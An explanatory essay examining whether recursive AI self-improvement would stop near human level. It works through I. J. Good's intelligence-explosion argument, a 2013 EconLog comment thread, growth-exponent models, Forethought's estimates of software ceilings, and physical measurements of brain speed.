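# Would recursive self-improvement stop near human level? The argument from the inefficiency of human cognition

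## The argument that self-improvement need not stop near human level

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI systems themselves. The idea is older than the term, and later writers usually quote the version by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention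 people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

That passage gives a reason to expect ability to rise, but does not settle how far. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered the possibility that machines might be superb at looking things up, and able to translate and write poetry at great speed, yet remain uninspired by the standards of gifted people. That would be a ceiling, a level of ability that a self-improving process approaches but cannot pass. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, and argued from cost. Once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one with that of a human baby might cost many times more, but reaching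 that of the baby Newton would then add only a small percentage. By 1965 Good guessed that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. Good had no measurements to support either figure.

Later writers have defined recursive self-improvement differently. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it from 2001 for improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, defined it more strictly. On his definition, a recursively improving program becomes better at improving itself and in theory never reaches diminishing returns, where each further gain in ability takes more effort than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,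 used the term far more widely, including for cases where people still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly die out. The AI company Anthropic reserves it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that its own systems could not yet do this. Ord's wide sense is the useful one for asking where the process stops, since excluding diminishing returns by definition partly settles that question in advance.

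### The exchange of September 2013

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued, in a long series of blog posts, about whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) is a free e-book of these posts. Hanson began with tools that people use to improve other tools. Such tools sometimes set off a burst of mutual improvement, but Hanson observed that these bursts usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

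The economist Bryan Caplan announced the e-book on the blog EconLog (Econlib 2013). He agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of the cleverest people, would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found one plausible.

Caplan's first objection was that nobody has observed clever creatures making themselves cleverer. Adults with high IQs typically get no smarter over time, and neither do people who devote their lives to studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" Caplan asked. His second objection was that real self-reinforcing processes eventually "asymptote", or level off. Even if a clever creature could repeatedly raise its own intelligence, he expected each step to be smaller than the one before. Caplan said he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. He remained sceptical, and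 paid Yudkowsky $100 on the terms that Yudkowsky would pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan 2017).

Readers began to reply within hours. A commenter called Carl pointed out that people lack the technology to re-engineer their own brains, whereas programmers rewrite software every day. Carl accepted that technologies level off, but noted that they often do so far beyond anything in the biological world, citing nuclear weapons, interplanetary spacecraft and fibre-optic cable.

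A commenter called jsalvatier stated the argument most compactly, in a reply on 5 September. jsalvatier answered the first objection by saying that clever people have no high-leverage way to modify how their brains work, while a machine with access to its own source code does. The answer to the second was that a process which must stop eventually need not stop at a value "you or I would think of as reasonable". jsalvatier argued that human intelligence looks "massively inefficient", so relatively simple changes should bring large improvements once someone can make them. The comment's two examples are running at 100 times the speed and having 100 times the working memory.

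Each example is a change of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Speed here means serial speed, the rate at which one mind takes steps that must follow one another, not the number of minds working in parallel. A person thinking 100 times faster would do a year's thinking in under four days. Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once, such as the few figures someone keeps in mind while doing a sum.

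Eelco Hoogendoorn joined the thread to dispute that human intelligence is inefficient, saying that anyone not astonished by what the brain does with its few watts had not really thought about it. Hoogendoorn argued that a neuron switches using single molecules, unlike a large, slow transistor, and does so at an energy efficiency that "silicon can only dream of". Hoogendoorn expected superhuman intelligence one day, though sooner from a genetically engineered, supersized brain in a vat than from transistors. But Hoogendoorn thought anything beyond the human mind would run into physical limits fairly quickly, so there would not be much of an intelligence explosion.

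### The reply as a set of premises

The reply to Caplan's second objection is easier to examine as five premises:

1. The process of self-improvement stops somewhere.
2. Nothing ties that stopping point to human level.
3. Human cognition is far below what is possible.
4. Some of the shortfall is easy to remove.
5. A self-improving system can remove it.

If all five hold, a self-improving system that reaches human level should go well past it before it stops.

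Premise 1 is a small concession to Caplan. Ord, who works with models in which ability rises to infinity at a finite date, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen.

Premise 2 assumes that there is no reason for self-improvement to stop near human level, so finding such a reason would undermine it. In 1962 Good considered one possibility, that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. Such a limit would apply to machines as well as people. Good preferred anatomical explanations for why human brains are not larger, such as that a larger head might make people top-heavy or that a taller body might strain the bones. Those limits would not apply to machines. Much of the case for premise 2 depends on which kind of explanation is right. Also,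 if nothing ties self-improvement to human level, it could just as well stop below that level.

Hoogendoorn and jsalvatier used "efficient" for different quantities, so Hoogendoorn's objection does not contradict premise 3. Hoogendoorn meant work done per unit of energy, while the examples in jsalvatier's comment are about speed and capacity, regardless of energy use. A brain can do very well on the first measure and poorly on the second, much as a bicycle is a very efficient vehicle but a slow one. Good called the brain "extremely efficient" in the same paper in which he held that machines would far surpass people. The energy objection does apply to premise 4. If silicon needs far more power than a neuron for the same work, a mind 100 times faster may be possible but expensive to run.

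A second worry about premise 4 is that speed and memory may be the easiest faults to name but not the most important. Herbert Caron, another commenter in the Econlib thread, complained that people discuss AI too readily in terms of speed and storage, when good thinking depends on retrieving the one pertinent item among millions and judging it well. Good had likewise found the "near magic" of human memory in recall rather than retention. A hundredfold larger working memory would be much less useful to a mind that filled it with the wrong things.

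Premise 5 answers Caplan's first objection. Yudkowsky (2013) had already given a fuller version of this answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report included in the e-book that Caplan announced. People gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers, but unlike an AI, they could never use those gains to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental routines. On this view, the failure of clever people to make themselves cleverer is little evidence about a system that can modify its own machinery, because people cannot modify theirs. This seems right as far as it goes, although "access to source code" overstates how directly present-day AI can be edited. A language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet read and correct these line by line as a programmer corrects a program. The available edits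 are less direct, such as a better training process, further training, or better software around the model, but they still offer far more leverage than a person has over a brain.

Yampolskiy raises a difficulty for the two examples. He argues that buying more memory or a faster processor improves almost any system, but isn't recursive improvement because the system gets no better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. The 100-fold changes might then be a single large improvement rather than a continuing series. One reply is that a system doing AI research 100 times faster is better at improving itself, unless something outside its thinking, such as the wait for experiments to finish, limits its progress.

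### Whether a ceiling exists, how high it is, and whether progress dies out first

In their exchange about levelling off, Caplan and jsalvatier both conflate three questions: whether there is a ceiling, how high it is, and whether progress becomes negligible before reaching it.

If there is a ceiling, Caplan was right that the steps must eventually shrink. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) explains this with an exam marked out of a hundred. A student can never gain more marks than the ones still missing, so the gains from further study must shrink towards zero. But shrinking gains do not determine where the process ends up. Suppose a system starts at a human level of 1, the ceiling is 1,000, and each round of improvement closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first round adds about 100, the second about 90, and the third about 81. Each step is smaller than the last, as Caplan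 expected, but after seven rounds the system is at more than 500 times human level.

The height of the ceiling is therefore a separate matter that depends on what imposes it. Ord lists six possibilities. Some are far off, such as the limits of intelligence itself or of the resources in one solar system. Others are nearer, such as the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and gaps in the available training data. The last is that the ascent stalls early because of some limitation in the AI that began it. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run, provides a simple example of early stalling. Yampolskiy describes one that optimises its own code. It might make itself 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, until after a few more passes nothing is left to improve. The process is self-reinforcing, but it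 levels off at about a quarter faster than the starting speed. Anthropic describes a stall close to human level, in which more computing power and data cannot produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The company thinks this unlikely, since none of the trends it measures has slowed yet.

Progress can also become negligible without a ceiling. If the first round adds 1, the second a half, the third a third, and so on, the total grows without limit, as Ord notes, but it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. A sceptic who argues from diminishing returns can therefore drop the claim that there is a ceiling without weakening the argument much. Yudkowsky set out this position as the "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the investment of computing power. The Global Priorities Institute's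 *Summary* of the sceptical paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues similarly that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, so future AI systems will have to work on the harder ones. The *Summary* adds that a single component that resists improvement, such as storage or search, can hold back all the rest.

The time from one system to its successor, which Ord calls the generation time, matters as well as the effort. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Large gains that each took decades would not look like an explosion to anyone living through them.

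### From brains to software

The evidence in jsalvatier's comment is all about brains, but recursive self-improvement improves software. Brains are slow and hold little in mind, which shows that something could outdo a brain, but not that an AI of human ability has the same faults left to fix. Such an AI might already run on very fast chips and have a context window (the amount of text a language model can take into account at once) that holds several books. If it needed those advantages to match a person, its human-level performance already includes their benefit. For example, a program that must run 100 times faster than a human to do as well as a human can't become 100 times better by catching up on speed.

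The inference from brains is safest for software that works as a brain does. A faithful simulation of a brain could run faster than the brain itself on a fast enough computer, and Carl seems to have had this in mind when writing that speedups need no improvement on human architecture. For other kinds of software, facts about the brain support a weaker conclusion. If skulls, bones and the supply of food explain why people are no cleverer than they are, then nothing in the problem of intelligence itself creates a barrier at human level. That supports premise 2, but it doesn't show that any particular machine could improve easily.

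Premises 4 and 5 need evidence about the software. One measure is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If researchers keep getting the same ability out of less computing, the earlier software used more than it needed, whatever is true of neurons. However, Ord cautions that a system with unlimited effective compute might still fall short of people at tasks whose output is hard to score cleanly, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

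## Growth models and the distance to the ceiling

An equation makes it easier to keep apart the questions of whether a ceiling exists, how high it is, and whether progress becomes negligible first. People who model recursive self-improvement usually start from this one:

dA/dt = kA^n

Here A is the ability of an AI system, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The power n, called the growth exponent, determines how the speed of improvement depends on current ability. At n = 0, ability rises at a constant speed. At n = 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. Above 1, doubling the ability more than doubles the speed. Below 0, improvement slows as ability rises, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the system's skill at finding them.

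For example, let A = 1 be human level and k = 1 per year. Every version of the process then starts at the same speed, one human level per year, and only the exponent differs.

| Growth exponent n | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 50 | 5,000 | 500 billion |
| 0 | 1.0 | 9 | 99 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 18 | 2,000 |
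| 1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

In this family of models, diminishing returns alone never produce a ceiling. At n = −1, each year's gain is smaller than the last, yet ability still passes 100 and would pass any other level given enough time. However, diminishing returns can slow progress so much that it stops for most practical purposes, as with a wait of 5,000 years.

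Diminishing returns don't by themselves imply slow progress, because the pace constant k matters as much as the exponent n. With n = −1 and k = 1,000, for example, ability would reach 100 in five years.

Ord points out that the model has no ceiling because of its formula. A power law applies the same rule at every level of ability, so no level can be the last. Anyone who uses the equation has already assumed there is no ceiling, so they can't cite the result as evidence against one.

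For exponents above 1, the equation has ability reaching infinity in a finite time, which is five years for n = 1.2. Whether ability does this matters less for the question of human level than it may seem. Ord describes growth laws that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in finite time, such as one where the speed of improvement is proportional to A log(A). A version of that law with the same starting speed as the others, dA/dt = A(1 + ln A), reaches a million in 2.7 years, two years sooner than the n = 1.2 process.

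### Adding a ceiling

The simplest way to put a ceiling into the exponential case is to multiply the speed by a factor that shrinks as ability approaches some maximum K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that run out of food or space. While A is far below K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracketed term goes to zero, and so does growth.

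With a ceiling at 3, a system that starts at human level reaches 1.7 after one year, 2.4 after two and 2.7 after three, then slowly approaches 3. With a ceiling at a million, it reaches 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two. It passes 100 after 4.6 years, as it would with no ceiling, and gets halfway to the ceiling after about 14 years. Both processes level off, as Caplan said they must, but the second does so near a million times human level, which would give him little comfort.

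Ord suggests that the braking term may represent a system running out of room for improvement as it nears some kind of perfection, or one straining under its own size and complexity. Strain could stop improvement well short of anything optimal. Good was worried about this second possibility when he wrote that very large brains might face insurmountable problems of organisation.

Most of the ceilings on Ord's list, such as the limits of intelligence itself or of silicon chips, would apply to any self-improving system that worked in the same way. The exception is Ord's "earlier limits", which are inherent in the particular AI that starts the process. If these limits halt improvement, two systems with different initial flaws could reach very different levels of intelligence, and one might stall near human level while the other did not. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to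 learn about the world, and could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Ord notes that discussions sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient.

### Whether better machines are better designers

The equation doesn't specify the exponent for machines that design machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises and concluded that the crucial one is a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. At a steady 10%, the 49th machine would be more than 100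 times as intelligent as a person.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only from human level to whatever counts as superintelligence. He suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold.

He considers three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, intelligent systems may not be especially good designers, or returns may diminish. He illustrates the last with a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a limit only 21% above the starting point. Diminishing returns can therefore create a low ceiling if gains shrink by a constant fraction each generation. Under the power law, gains never shrink that quickly, so there is no ceiling.

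Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious obstacle inherent in intelligence and design, but he expected them to be weaker than this. He thought a 10% gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs that produced a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence was that small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences in what they design, as with Alan Turing and the computer. One famous case is weak evidence for a law that has to hold over dozens of generations, and Turing also built on other people's accumulated mathematics.

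Chalmers's reply on upper limits is stronger. The laws of physics may well cap intelligence somewhere, but it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the cap so recently. This is the best short argument for premise 2, that nothing ties the stopping point to human level. It depends on a limit at human level being a coincidence, so it is weaker against limits that have a reason to be there. For example, an AI that learns mainly from what people have written might stall near human level because of its training data. Chalmers also allows that humans may sit at a local maximum, a point from which every small change makes things worse. He doubts this would trap a designer for long, because a mind can be varied in so many directions and because an engineer can jump to a distant design that evolution could not reach by small steps.

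*Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes the proportionality thesis is true and gets a much less dramatic result. Proportionate gains give n = 1, which means exponential growth, but exponential growth can be slow. Suppose that in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI becomes as good at AI research as all the world's researchers together. It then adds one year's worth of progress per year to the 80 years' worth already made, a growth rate of just over 1%, and needs more than half a century to double its abilities. The example leaves out faster hardware and extra copies, and it depends on measuring ability in years of past research. But it shows that matching the researchers who built it would not by itself make a system's progress fast.

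The essay also illustrates diminishing returns by imagining all possible improvements sorted from the best value to the worst, then grouped so that each group doubles the quality of the software. If each group takes twice as much work as the one before, a system whose output doubles with each group will keep doubling at a constant pace. If the work more than doubles, progress slows, and if it less than doubles, progress speeds up.

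Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, proposed a more pessimistic law in January 2018 on the blog of the university's centre for information technology policy. He started from chess, where exponential growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency had produced only linear gains in playing strength for more than 30 years. If designing machines is like playing chess, the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence. Ability after a time T is then roughly proportional to T log(T), "barely more than linear".

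To compare Felten's law with the earlier examples, we can add a constant so that it starts at the same speed, which gives dA/dt = 1 + ln(A). Ability then reaches 10 in under four years and 100 in about 23, but takes some 73,000 years to reach a million. So even on Felten's assumption, ability would keep growing past human level, though without an explosion. Whether it could reach 100 in a practical amount of time would depend on k.

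Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design has this character, but said that nobody can know for sure and put the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* reports similar evidence against Chalmers's argument. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential improvements in hardware led to linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

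### How the choice of scale changes the picture

The evidence from chess depends on how one measures playing strength. The usual measure is the Elo rating, on which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Ord notes that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Each extra 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The two descriptions are equally correct.

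The same thing happens in the growth equation. With n = −1, the slowest case in the examples, ability (A) takes 5,000 years to reach 100, but A² rises by 2 every year. Someone who measured ability by A² would see no diminishing returns.

Chalmers saw this problem too. For any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so he limited the argument to measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence. This constraint is weak because our intuitions barely help us judge whether one mind is 10 or 1,000 times as intelligent as another.

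Changing the measurement scale can even create or remove a ceiling. Suppose an AI gets 90% of tasks right, then 99%, then 99.9%. Its accuracy is levelling off just below 100%, but its average run between mistakes is growing from 10 tasks to 100 to 1,000, and would become infinite if accuracy became perfect. Ord applies this to the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR, which measure how long a task an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test, but it would not show that the system was as creative as a person or learned as quickly.

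The choice of scale affects how far past human level self-improvement gets, but not whether it gets past, because a more capable system scores higher on every scale that keeps the same order. A figure such as "100 times human" has a definite meaning only for quantities that people can count, like speed or computing power.

### Deriving the growth exponent

Economists avoid some of this trouble by measuring AI in units of labour. Their starting point is a law of technological progress that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, as part of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

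dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

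Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the original equation with n = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling harder by a factor of 2^β. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger. In the borderline case, r = 1, each group of improvements takes twice as much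 work as the last.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds the computing power that researchers need for experiments to the model. An extra exponent α gives the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments, and the ratio becomes r = λα/β. The paper's central values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.2 and n = 1.05, so each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. This is only slightly faster than exponential growth, and a small change in any of the three values would be enough to make it slower than exponential. If experiments placed no limit on progress, so that α = 1, the same λ and β would give r = 2.4.

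Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, based on past software progress and several rough adjustments. With the other central values unchanged, that range corresponds to growth exponents between about 0.55 and 1.22. None of these exponents gives growth nearly as slow as the 5,000-year case at n = −1.

Ord observes that the A in this derivation is efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a million efficient copies of a mediocre researcher might never do what one great researcher can, so a model of efficiency cannot rule out that the quality of AI thought will stall at human level. Forethought tries to include quality by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as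 running twice as many copies. This requires guessing how many extra copies a given gain in quality is worth.

### The shortest possible round of improvement

These equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in rounds. Ord shows that this makes it much harder for ability to become infinite in a finite time. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite. Ability can reach infinity by some date only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit in before then.

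The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. In it, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades to develop, and a better way of training language models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

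If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes another 3. Speed passes 100 times the starting level after four and a half years, and a million times after less than eight. With this minimum, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time and the growth rate stops rising, but there is still no ceiling, and speed continues to grow exponentially and very fast.

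Ord thinks AI as a whole could plausibly progress in three stages. Progress first accelerates as AI takes over the research and rounds get shorter, then continues at a steady exponential rate set by the shortest achievable round, and finally levels off as it nears some ceiling. If each round adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the middle stage is linear and progress takes far longer. A sceptic could reasonably argue that progress would be slow, since experiments, training runs and factories all take time that faster thinking does not remove.

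### Why early progress does not reveal the end point

The logistic equation shows why researchers can't predict where self-improvement will stop by measuring its first stages. At human level, a process with a ceiling of 1,000 times human ability grows only 0.1% more slowly than one with a ceiling of a million times. No existing measure of AI ability is nearly precise enough to detect that difference. A ceiling of three times human ability would slow growth by a third from the start, but researchers could not distinguish this from a smaller growth constant k with a single measurement of the growth rate.

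Ord argues that, for growth laws of any shape, whether a process explodes depends on how speed relates to ability over the whole range. A strong stretch can make up for a weak one elsewhere, so measuring the exponent over a short stretch gives limited evidence. Ord still thinks a value above 1 should count somewhat in favour of an explosion and a value below 1 somewhat against. If monthly growth in some measure rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, many economists' models would imply that the measure reaches infinity, but the same figures also fit a curve that never does.

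Proponents can't extrapolate from a few years of rapid progress to a ceiling far above human level. Sceptics also can't take a slowdown as a sign that the ceiling is near, because growth may pick up again when someone finds a new method. Ord suggests also tracking how the exponent changes over time and how far generation times can still fall.

### How far away the ceiling might be

Because growth rates are such weak evidence about the ceiling, its height has to be estimated another way. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* noted that a program's efficiency at a given task has a maximum, so a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Another commenter, replying to a claim about how much room remains above humans, wrote that we might be 90% of the way to the limit or 1%, and that nobody can currently tell which.

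Forethought's rough estimate compares the computation needed to train an AI with the computation a person uses to learn. A brain might perform the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24 operations. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to do all of an AI company's research would take 10^28 operations, which would make it 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less efficient at learning than a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, they give a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

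This step turns around Hoogendoorn's objection that the brain is astonishingly efficient and so leaves little room for improvement. If an AI needs 10,000 times as much computing as a brain to learn the same things, the brain's efficiency proves that a far better learning method exists, and the more efficient the brain is, the more room the AI has to improve. A self-improving AI that reached human level by using more computing than a person does could therefore still improve a great deal, even if human cognition were close to perfect.

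However, the brain proves only that human ability is possible with 10^24 operations, while Forethought's estimate is about how much ability better methods could get out of 10^28. A learner as efficient as the brain could use 10^28 operations for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of study, which would surely make it more capable than any person. How much more capable depends on whether extra learning keeps adding ability, and the brain offers no evidence on that because nobody lives long enough to learn that much.

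Forethought then asks how far human learning itself is from the limit, and lists seven possible sources of improvement.

| Source of improvement | Size of the gain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000 times | A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. Language models train most efficiently on about 20 pieces of data per adjustable number. |
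| More relevant data | 3–10 times or more | Experts spend only part of their lives studying their own subject. |
| Better data | 3–300 times | Skilled teachers can present material much better than people usually meet it, and AI could produce examples of superhuman work. |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3–100 times | Signals in the brain are slow, and each connection can adjust only to what happens nearby. |
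| Combining the best human traits | 3–10 times | People differ widely in ability, and one system could combine the advantages of many. |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 times | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome has little room for complicated instructions. |
| Better coordination | 3–10 times | People have to communicate through language, whereas AI systems could exchange their internal states directly. |

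The low figures multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high figures to about 14. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the upper end to 10. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a shorter research note, uses the same range for the brain but a larger training run, and arrives at about 12 for software alone. Making better chips, and more of them, would add to that.

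The first row contributes the most to the upper end, and it depends on applying a rule for language models to the brain. Forethought acknowledges that the best balance of data and connections may be completely different for brains. There is a better argument that some gain is possible than that it would be this large. Animals die before they can study for thousands of years, so evolution could not select for brains that would benefit from doing so.

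Readers criticised the range when Davidson posted the paper online. One asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million, when the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. The same reader thought that the statistics and formal modelling made the estimate look more rigorous than the evidence justified. Davidson agreed that the figure for better algorithms was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how learning could improve beyond the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the answers. He conceded that he had probably understated the uncertainty, but maintained that the exercise was informative because the interviews might have turned up no large improvements.

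There is also reason to suspect that the range is too high. Forethought notes that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency at a fixed level of ability is about two orders of magnitude, in the three years after GPT-2, an early language model. A gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be unprecedented for AI software. A reader countered that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than what evolution had already produced.

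Orders of magnitude of effective compute don't measure ability, but Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a gain of six, the bottom of the range, might produce. Starting from 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed, it might lead to 30 million systems thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would exceed the top human expert by three times the gap between a median expert and a top one. If that is even roughly right, the whole range lies well above human level. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that ability will keep rising with effective compute at the rate it has in the past. Davidson acknowledged in the discussion that he had not thought carefully enough about data. Much recent progress came from training models on the internet, and AI researchers can't repeat that gain by discovering another source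 of data like it.

### What the model implies about speed

To combine its ceiling with the growth law, Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would accelerate for about the first two and then slow down. Forethought warns that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until just before the ceiling.

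Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values for each uncertain quantity, keeping computing power constant. They measured progress in years at the recent rate, which was about a tenfold increase in effective compute per year. In 57% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

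Both percentages owe a great deal to one input, the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. The authors assume that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster, with a central guess of 8, based partly on a survey of five researchers. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to advance six times as fast as before, and ten years requires twenty times. The assumed speed-up exceeds six in 60% of cases and twenty in 17%, so a constant pace, with no feedback and no ceiling, would have produced almost the same headline figures. (The second match is partly luck, because in four runs out of ten the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, and runs that accelerate make up the difference.)

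The height of the ceiling matters more for the extreme outcomes than for the moderate ones. In response to a reader, Davidson raised the top of the range for improvements beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points. The chance of fifteen years within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

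## Physical measurements of the brain

Premise 3, that human cognition is far below what is possible, can be tested against physical measurements of the brain's speed, the information it handles and the energy it uses.

### Time

Neurons signal to each other mainly with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, typically fires a few times per second (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Strong stimuli can drive the cells that feed the optic nerve to about 50 spikes per second. The transistors in a processor switch in time with a clock that ticks several billion times per second. Even if a brain could take a useful step every millisecond, a processor would take steps millions of times faster.

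Signals also travel slowly in the brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres per second, and many fibres in the cortex are far slower. Electrical signals on a circuit board travel at roughly half the speed of light. A fast fibre takes a millisecond to carry a signal ten centimetres, while a wire takes less than a millionth of that time.

In a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by the engineer Jacob Cannell, Yudkowsky says that neurons can perform about 100 operations in sequence per second, while chips can perform a billion. At 100 steps per second, a person who recognises an object in half a second has time for only about 50 sequential steps, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel.

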